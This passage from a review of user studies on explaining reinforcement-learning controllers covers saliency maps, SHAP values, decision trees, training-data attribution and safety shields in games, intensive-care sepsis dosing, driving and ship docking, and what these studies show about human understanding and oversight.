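Zhang, Papenhausen and Mueller (2026), in *CausalXRL*, compared Shapley values with causal graphs. They asked eight experienced strategy-game players to predict what would happen a few steps later in MicroRTS, a simplified strategy game. In one condition, the players could see SHAP values and look back through earlier states. In the other, they could not look back but had a graph of how the numbers of units and buildings affect one another (for example, more barracks lead to more long-range units).

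All eight answers were correct when players used the graphs, compared with four of eight when they used SHAP values. Each player apparently answered once in each condition. If so, four players did better with the graphs and none did worse, and a split that one-sided would occur by chance one time in eight. Zhang and colleagues call the result exploratory.

The task also favoured the graphs, because it was about later steps and SHAP values explain only the current output. The result is a reason not to use SHAP values to forecast a game, but it is little evidence of how well they explain the current action.

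### Telling agents apart

*Towards a Combined Local and Global Explanation Framework for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Huber, 2024) reports three user studies. The first tested saliency maps using three Pac-Man agents. One had learned from the normal game score, one earned rewards only for eating power pills, and one lost extra points when a ghost caught it.

The 133 participants watched short videos of the agents. Half saw moments chosen at random from the agents' games, and half saw moments that HIGHLIGHTS had selected as important. In each half, some people saw plain videos and others saw a green saliency map as well. Everyone then compared the agents in pairs and chose which one should play on their behalf, earning a small payment for each correct choice. They also picked the objects they thought mattered most to each agent, gaining points for correct objects and losing points for wrong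 ones.

| Video | Better agent chosen (%) | Score for picking objects | Satisfaction (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random moments | 54 | 1.50 | 3.17 |
| Random moments with maps | 65 | 0.73 | 3.12 |
| Important moments | 70 | 2.50 | 3.63 |
| Important moments with maps | 71 | 2.55 | 3.52 |

(The satisfaction ratings are for the task of describing the agents.)

Guessing would give 50% in the first column, so people who watched random moments could hardly tell which agent was better. Showing important moments helped with both tasks, but adding saliency maps to those moments made almost no difference.

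For randomly chosen moments, the maps may have helped people choose an agent (p = 0.062), but the score for picking objects fell by half. Huber tested only whether that score improved and got a p-value of 0.965. A test for harm would have given roughly 0.04, which is some evidence of harm, though weak given the number of comparisons.

The maps seemed to help slightly when people described each agent's strategy in their own words. Among those who saw important moments, descriptions scored an average of 2.13 with maps and 1.50 without (p = 0.088). People who saw maps were more likely to write, correctly, that the agent attended to the area around Pac-Man. Huber notes that Anderson and colleagues, who also asked people to describe agents' strategies, found a similar borderline benefit (p = 0.086) using still images of hand-picked states.

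The effect was small partly because many people seem to have ignored the maps. Fewer than a third of participants' explanations for their answers mentioned the green areas. In pilot studies, some people misread widely scattered highlights as a sign of a good agent that considers a lot of information, when the agent had not yet learned what was important.

### Recognising what an agent is after

In a harder test, Towers and colleagues asked 100 people to identify an agent's goal from a game situation and an explanation. They had trained four Ms. Pac-Man agents, each with a different goal: to eat dots, to eat energy pills and then ghosts, to survive, or to lose a life as fast as possible.

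Each person answered four questions with each of four kinds of explanation: a video of the agent in a similar situation during training, a description of the rewards the agent expected over the next 40 steps, a statement of its next action, and a saliency map.

| Explanation | Correct goal (%) | Ease (1–5) | Understanding (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video from training | 53.0 | 3.23 | 3.56 |
| Expected rewards | 34.9 | 2.61 | 3.01 |
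| Next action | 28.7 | 3.06 | 3.50 |
| Saliency map | 22.5 | 2.72 | 3.23 |

Guessing among the four goals would be right 25% of the time, so the saliency maps did not help people identify the agent's goal. For each goal, people's most common answer after seeing a map was wrong. Towers and colleagues suggest that networks rely on different parts of the screen for a given goal than people expect.

The result for expected rewards is weaker than it looks because it depends mostly on the agent that tried to lose a life, which people identified 50.5% of the time. That agent was the only one with negative rewards, so people could identify it by the minus sign. For the other three goals, the results were close to chance.

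The same agent is also the closest these experiments come to a faulty controller. With saliency maps, people most often thought it was trying to eat dots, and no more than 25 of the 100 answers were right. When people knew only the next action, they chose "survive" or "eat dots" in 255 of 400 answers, although those were the goals in only half of the questions. Towers and colleagues suspect that people prefer to believe an agent is playing sensibly. If so, anyone looking for faults would have to overcome that assumption.

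The experiment has some weaknesses. Several participants said they found the task or the explanations confusing, and the agents did not always play well. The saliency maps were also designed to explain an agent's next action, not its goals. But people do draw conclusions about goals from such maps, as in the earlier claim that Breakout agents aim for tunnels, and in this experiment the participants' conclusions were mostly wrong.

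### Why ratings can rise while performance does not

In the experiment by Towers and colleagues, people rated the next action almost as high for understanding (3.50) as the training video (3.56), although they identified nearly twice as many goals with the video. A statement such as "the agent will move left" is easy to understand, but it fits several goals. People were probably rating how well they understood the explanation, while the test measured how well they understood the agent. By contrast, the description of expected rewards got the lowest ratings on every scale but the second-highest accuracy.

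People's confidence was also a poor guide to whether they were right, except with the video, the one explanation that worked well. With the video, people were right in 60.3% of the answers they felt very confident about and 31.2% of those they felt unconfident about. When they felt very confident after seeing a saliency map, they were right only 24.4% of the time, and after seeing the next action, 20.8%. People therefore had little warning when an explanation was useless.

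People's ratings may not match their performance even when they know their scores. In the first robot experiment, Boggess and colleagues told participants how many questions they had answered correctly before asking for ratings. Participants did over a third better with the new summary but rated it significantly higher on only one of seven scales, completeness. Boggess and colleagues think the older graphs' resemblance to familiar flowcharts may have helped their ratings. In the second experiment, ratings rose on all seven scales along with performance.

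Ratings and performance also rose together in the StarCraft II building scenario, where 42% of ratings for distal explanations gave the top mark for understanding, compared with 19% for causal ones. Ratings sometimes match performance, but ratings alone don't show when they do, so a study that reports only satisfaction or trust is weak evidence that a plot works.

### Task, measure and expertise

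Much of the apparent conflict between these studies comes from differences in their tasks. When people had to forecast behaviour or recognise a goal, explanations that showed or described what happens later (the training videos, distal explanations and causal graphs) did well. Saliency maps and SHAP values, which mark the inputs to one output, did badly.

Huber's later studies fit this pattern to some extent. They tested reward decomposition, which shows how much of the expected return comes from each source of reward, and counterfactual images, which show how the screen would have to change for the agent to act differently. Huber concludes that reward decomposition, which is built into the agent, worked better than the explanations added after training. But people could explore the explanations in these later studies interactively, whereas the saliency maps appeared in videos. Huber thinks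 the interactive format was an advantage.

A fairer test of a path plot or a bar chart would have people say which change in the inputs would change the action. For the docking ship, people might see a path that tests obstacle distance and speed, then say whether the network would still reverse the thrusters if the ship were slower. The "why not" part of the second robot experiment comes closest to this test. People read which conditions were missing and then predicted what the robots would do in a new situation, but those explanations concerned completed tasks, not sensor readings.

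Whether a plot appears to help can also depend on how understanding is measured. Huber's saliency maps did not help people who picked objects from a list, but they may have helped people who wrote descriptions. People using the list could not report noticing that the agent attended to the area around Pac-Man.

Expertise may also matter, but the evidence is limited. Seventeen people in Huber's comparison task had taken a course in AI or done research in it. Those who saw maps chose the better agent in 19 of 24 comparisons, while those who saw important moments without maps did so in 8 of 15. With four or five people in each group, one or two unusual participants could explain the difference.

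In the StarCraft II study, people's experience of the game did not correlate significantly with their scores. A ship's operator would resemble the experienced player more than the AI researcher, because they would know a lot about ships but possibly nothing about how to read an attribution plot.

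## What have studies in medicine, driving and shipping found?

The most direct evidence from a dangerous setting comes from intensive care. Researchers there have tested how doctors respond to a reinforcement-learning system that recommends treatment for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Doctors treat sepsis partly with intravenous fluids and vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure. Too much or too little of either can be fatal, and nobody knows the best dose for a particular patient.

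The AI Clinician learned from the hospital records of about 17,000 patients. It sorts patients into 750 groups with similar measurements and recommends the same doses for everyone in a group. From 25 combinations of fluid and vasopressor levels, it chooses the one it estimates would most reduce deaths. A doctor decides whether to follow the recommendation.

### Doctors with and without explanations

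Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, asked 86 intensive-care doctors to choose doses for patients described on a computer screen. Each doctor completed four practice cases and then 12 more. In some cases, doctors saw only the patient's data. In others, they also saw the doses that other doctors had given similar patients, the AI's recommended doses, or the AI's recommended doses with an explanation. Different doctors saw the same patient under different conditions, so the researchers could measure how much the doses differed from those chosen using the data alone.

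| Added information | Average change in fluid (ml per hour) | Average change in vasopressor (mcg/kg/min) |
|---|---|---|
| Other doctors' doses | 70 | 0.04 |
| AI's doses | 90 | 0.05 |
| AI's doses with an explanation | 85 | 0.05 |

The AI's advice changed what doctors prescribed, but adding an explanation had no further measurable effect. Doctors rated the explanation's usefulness at about 2 out of 5, and those who rated it higher did not follow the explained advice more closely. There was no correct dose to compare the prescriptions with, so these figures measure how much the advice influenced doctors but not whether it improved their prescribing.

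The explanation was also weak. It listed the five measurements on which the patient was closest to the group's average, so temperature could top the list by matching the average exactly, even if it had no bearing on the recommended dose. Some doctors commented that the listed measurements made little physiological sense.

Sivaraman, Bukowski and colleagues (2023), in *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate*, used a rebuilt version of the same system and asked 24 clinicians to think aloud as they treated four patients. The clinicians received no AI advice for the first patient, a written recommendation for the second, and a recommendation with a chart of SHAP values for the third. For the fourth, the chart instead compared five possible treatments by their estimated value and by how often doctors had chosen them.

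Clinicians rated the AI 0.83 points more useful on a seven-point scale with the SHAP chart than with the text alone. But they chose the recommended treatment about 42% of the time with either version, compared with 33% when they saw no recommendation, a difference of about two decisions in 24. The charts always came last, so the higher ratings may partly reflect growing familiarity with the system.

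The comments suggest that the steady average hid opposite effects. One clinician dropped a plan to start vasopressors after seeing the chart of alternatives. Another rejected the advice because the SHAP chart highlighted low blood urea nitrogen, and the clinician could not see why that called for fluids. A third had expected the advice to depend on a different measurement and put extra effort into guessing where the advice came from.

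Sivaraman and colleagues found that seven clinicians ignored the AI throughout, two always accepted some part of its advice, and three either followed a recommendation completely or disregarded it. The other 12 "negotiated": they might accept the fluids but not the vasopressor, for example, or delay one drug to see whether the other worked. The AI Clinician learned the value of complete treatments, so its estimates may not apply when a doctor adopts only part of one.

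The SHAP chart and the list of five measurements both described why a patient belonged to a group, not why the system recommended a particular dose. The SHAP values came from a separate classifier that predicted group membership, so even a perfect chart would have left out the step from group to treatment. These studies are good evidence that a list of important inputs may not change experts' decisions, but they did not test an attribution for the recommended action itself.

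### When the advice is unsafe

People often defend explanations as a safeguard because a doctor who sees the reasons for bad advice should be able to reject it. The same London group tested this in a simulated hospital ward with a patient mannequin, working monitors and a researcher playing the nurse. *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (Festor, Nagendran and colleagues, 2025) reports the decisions of all 38 doctors who took part. Each doctor treated six patients with advice that the researchers had written themselves. The advice was safe for four patients and recommended dangerously high or low doses for the other two.

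Doctors said they would stop the AI from automatically giving 83% of the unsafe doses it recommended and 29% of the safe ones. The paper's abstract gives 92% for unsafe doses because it also counts cases where doctors asked for a senior opinion. Doctors would therefore have let through about six of the 76 unsafe recommendations without consulting a colleague. The unsafe doses were deliberately extreme and the doctors had no time limit, so doctors on a busy ward might miss subtler errors more often.

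Every recommendation came with four explanations: the estimated advantage over other doses, the predicted change in mortality, the five most important measurements, and three influential training cases. The study had no condition without explanations, so its results cannot show whether the explanations helped doctors reject bad advice.

Eye-tracking glasses recorded where 19 of the doctors looked. Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2024) report in *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour* that doctors' eyes settled on the AI screen an average of 962 times when the advice was unsafe and 704 times when it was safe. For a single explanation, the averages were 94 and 75, a difference that was not statistically significant. They conclude that the explanations did not appear to protect doctors from bad advice, but acknowledge that the sample was too small to rule out a real increase in attention.

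A bigger problem is that each patient's explanations were the same whether the advice was safe or unsafe. In a real system, the explanation for a strange dose might show a strange reason, such as heavy reliance on a faulty reading, but this experiment could not test whether doctors would notice. It confirmed that ratings are a poor guide, since doctors did not look more at the explanations they rated as more useful.

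### Predicting and checking a self-driving car

The most relevant driving study tested whether people could use a decision tree to predict what a car would do. Tambwekar and Gombolay (2023), in *Towards Reconciling Usability and Usefulness of Explainable AI Methodologies*, recruited 231 people online, showed them four eight-second clips of a simulated car on a three-lane highway, and asked them to predict its next actions. The participants then repeated the task with an explanation of the car's rules, given as a tree, a block of text, a clearer version of the text, or a short computer program.

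People given the tree got about 1.3 more of the four predictions right than those given the clearer text, but people rated the clearer text as significantly more useful. Those with little computer science experience also did relatively better with the clearer text, so the tree's advantage may not extend to everyone. Only 46 participants reported any computer science experience.

The car crashed in half of the introductory videos and reached the finish line in the other half, although all the videos used the same driving rules. People who saw a crash had a less favourable attitude to the explanation, but their predictions were no less accurate than those of people who saw the car finish.

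This is the clearest evidence that seeing a tree can help people predict what a controller will do, but it comes from an unusually favourable case. According to the 2024 journal version, *Towards reconciling usability and usefulness of policy explanations for sequential decision-making systems*, a person had specified the car's rules as a tree with three levels of tests, so every explanation was exact. A surrogate for a neural network would add errors of its own, and the docking ship's tree has 312 leaves, compared with eight in this one.

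Another study from the same research group, *Towards Balancing Preference and Performance through Adaptive Personalized Explainability* (Silva, Schrum and colleagues, 2025), found the opposite ranking. In it, 30 people directed a simulated car through a city with roadblocks. At each junction, an assistant suggested a turn and explained it with a sentence, a decision tree or a highlighted picture. About 30% of the suggestions were wrong. People preferred the sentences and made fewer mistakes with them than with the trees or pictures.

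The tasks probably account for much of the difference. The highway study asked people to apply a complete set of rules to new situations, which a tree makes easy. The city study asked people to spot signs of a bad suggestion they had been taught beforehand, such as a mention of the weather, and a telltale word is easy to find in a short sentence. The researchers also wrote these explanations by hand, so the mistakes do not show whether people could detect faults in a real controller from its plots.

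*Decisions that Explain Themselves* (2022) describes a system that explains an agent's choices in ordinary language. In a test with 14 participants, developers found 20.9% more abnormal behaviours and limitations with it than with a baseline method, and end users did 25.1% better in a driving task. Both percentages are very uncertain because there were so few participants.

### Tracing a choice to past accidents

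None of these explanations shows a developer which events in training led to a choice. Irfan, Khatim and Arief (2026) address this in *D'BEAST* using a car's "bad experiences", the moments in training when it hit something, left the road, failed to yield or came too close to an obstacle. They trained the car in CARLA, a driving simulator, in six stages that ended with a 232-metre loop containing a parked vehicle and a pedestrian.

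The controller is a large table instead of a neural network. For each combination of seven rounded-off features, the table holds an estimated return for each of nine actions. Every training step updates one entry, and the researchers logged all of these updates. Replaying the log reproduces the table exactly, so they could also replay it without the bad experiences, or with the experiences but without their penalties. These are the numbers of test runs, out of 40, in which each version reached the goal:

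| Training stage | Original | Bad experiences removed | Only their penalties removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loop | 40 | 27 | 9 |
| Pedestrian | 34 | 32 | 10 |
| Full task | 33 | 0 | 0 |

In the other three stages, the versions differed by no more than two runs. Removing only the penalties hurt performance more in two stages than removing the whole experience did, probably because the car still learns from the progress it made just before going off the road, with no penalty to offset it.

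The same replay can explain a single choice. In one state, the original car steered left and braked, while the version without bad experiences accelerated straight ahead and soon left the road. The search traced the difference to one event in training episode 435, when accelerating straight ahead in that state took the car off the road. With that event in the log, the estimated return for steering left and braking was 6.14 higher than for accelerating straight ahead, but without the event it was 1.49 lower.

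Irfan and colleagues examined 47 such choices. In 46 of them, removing a small group of bad experiences or their penalties made the original car choose the action that preceded the other version's failure. Removing the same number of unrelated bad experiences never changed the choice. But many choices in the full task were nearly tied, with a median gap of 0.009 between the two best actions, so a small edit could reverse them. The original car also rarely reached the examined states on its own runs.

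These tests examined only the controller, so they do not show whether a developer would find such an explanation useful. The method also depends on the table. Each update to the docking ship's network changes weights that affect many states at once, so finding the influence of one collision would require an approximation, which would introduce its own errors.

### Explaining what a safety layer blocks

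Another way to make a learned controller safer is to add a shield, a separate program that blocks dangerous actions. A shield is usually a very large table of states and permitted actions. In *Explainably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Rieder, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) turn that table into small decision trees.

The shield needs a model of how the world responds to each action. From this, a program calculates the risk that action a in state s will lead to an accident within h steps:

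$$\text{risk}(s,a,h) = \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\,\text{risk}(s',h-1)$$

Here P is the probability of reaching state s′, and risk(s′, h−1) is the risk that remains in that state if the controller takes the safest actions from then on. Suppose keeping the same speed has a 50% chance of leading to a state with a 20% risk of a crash, and otherwise leads to a state with no risk. Keeping the same speed then has a 10% risk, so a shield with a limit of 5% would block it.

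The explanation has three levels. The first tree classifies the state as safe, critical (some actions are too risky), dangerous (all actions are too risky) or unsafe (the accident has already happened). A second tree shows which actions the shield allows and why. If the user asks about a blocked action, a third tree shows how that action could lead to an accident even if the controller did everything right afterwards.

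In one example, a car is 4 metres from an obstacle. The first tree classifies the state as critical because the distance is between 3 and 10 metres. The second shows that the car may only brake, because it is closer than 5 metres. The third shows that keeping its speed would bring the car within 2 metres, where even braking could not prevent a collision.

Rieder and colleagues tried this on simulated highways and on an aircraft that must stay near the centreline as it taxis. These are some of the sizes, counting tests and leaves together for the trees:

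| Task | Shield table | Single tree | First-level tree | Second-level tree (average) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highway, two lanes, variable speed | 3,553 | 113 | 9 | 33 |
| Highway, three lanes, variable speed | 232,216 | 555 | 57 | 45 |
| Aircraft taxiing (one version) | 1,105 | 39 | 21 | 6 |

The first-level trees match the shield's classification of every state, so they avoid the fitting errors of a surrogate. But errors in the model of the world carry over to the trees. If the model leaves out small boats, the shield will not block a course towards one, and the trees will not show that the course is unsafe.

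These trees show which actions the controller may take, but not how it chooses among them. In a safe state the shield allows every action, so its trees don't explain why the vehicle turns left rather than right. But when the shield allows only one action, it fully determines what the vehicle does. Shapley values for the network could then be misleading, because they might explain a command that the shield had blocked.

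Rieder and colleagues measured how easy the explanations are to understand by tree size, and left a user study for future work. The tree that helped people in the highway prediction study had 15 tests and leaves in total. Some of the shield trees are smaller, but others are three or four times as large.

### Displays that still need a test

The docking displays designed by Gjærum and colleagues are also proposals, and Gjærum's later thesis, *Machine learning in robotics*, still presents them that way. The thesis also reports that linear model trees can show in real time what would have to change for the controller to act differently. That may suit an operator better than bars, but it too needs testing with seafarers.

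Seafarers might expect the docking controller to behave in ways it was not trained to, and the displays do not correct those expectations. The controller's training took no account of the international rules for avoiding collisions at sea. An operator who saw a long "obstacle" bar might still assume that the ship was giving way to another vessel as the rules require. The training also treated any contact with the quay as a crash, whereas real ships may touch the quay gently as they berth.

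Testing is also scarce in defence and security. *Reinforcement Learning for decision support in defense and security*, a review of the field, found almost no work on explaining a policy to the person making the decision. More than half of the articles it covered included no empirical test of their policies.

Deploying a system does not by itself provide the missing evidence. In December 2022, Zhongshan Hospital deployed a model that recommends insulin doses and explains them on screen. *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* describes a separate test in which eight clinicians chose doses for 40 patient records without AI, with the recommended dose, and with the dose and an explanation. This design can separate the effect of the explanation from that of the recommendation, but it measures accuracy against an expert panel rather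 than patient outcomes.

A similar test for the ship could use a bridge simulator. Seafarers would supervise dockings while seeing either the thruster commands alone or the commands and the four bars, and in some runs the controller would make a dangerous mistake. The researchers would record whether and how soon each seafarer took over, and how often seafarers interrupted a safe docking. In the dangerous runs, the bars would have to match the controller's actual commands, which the hospital simulation did not attempt.
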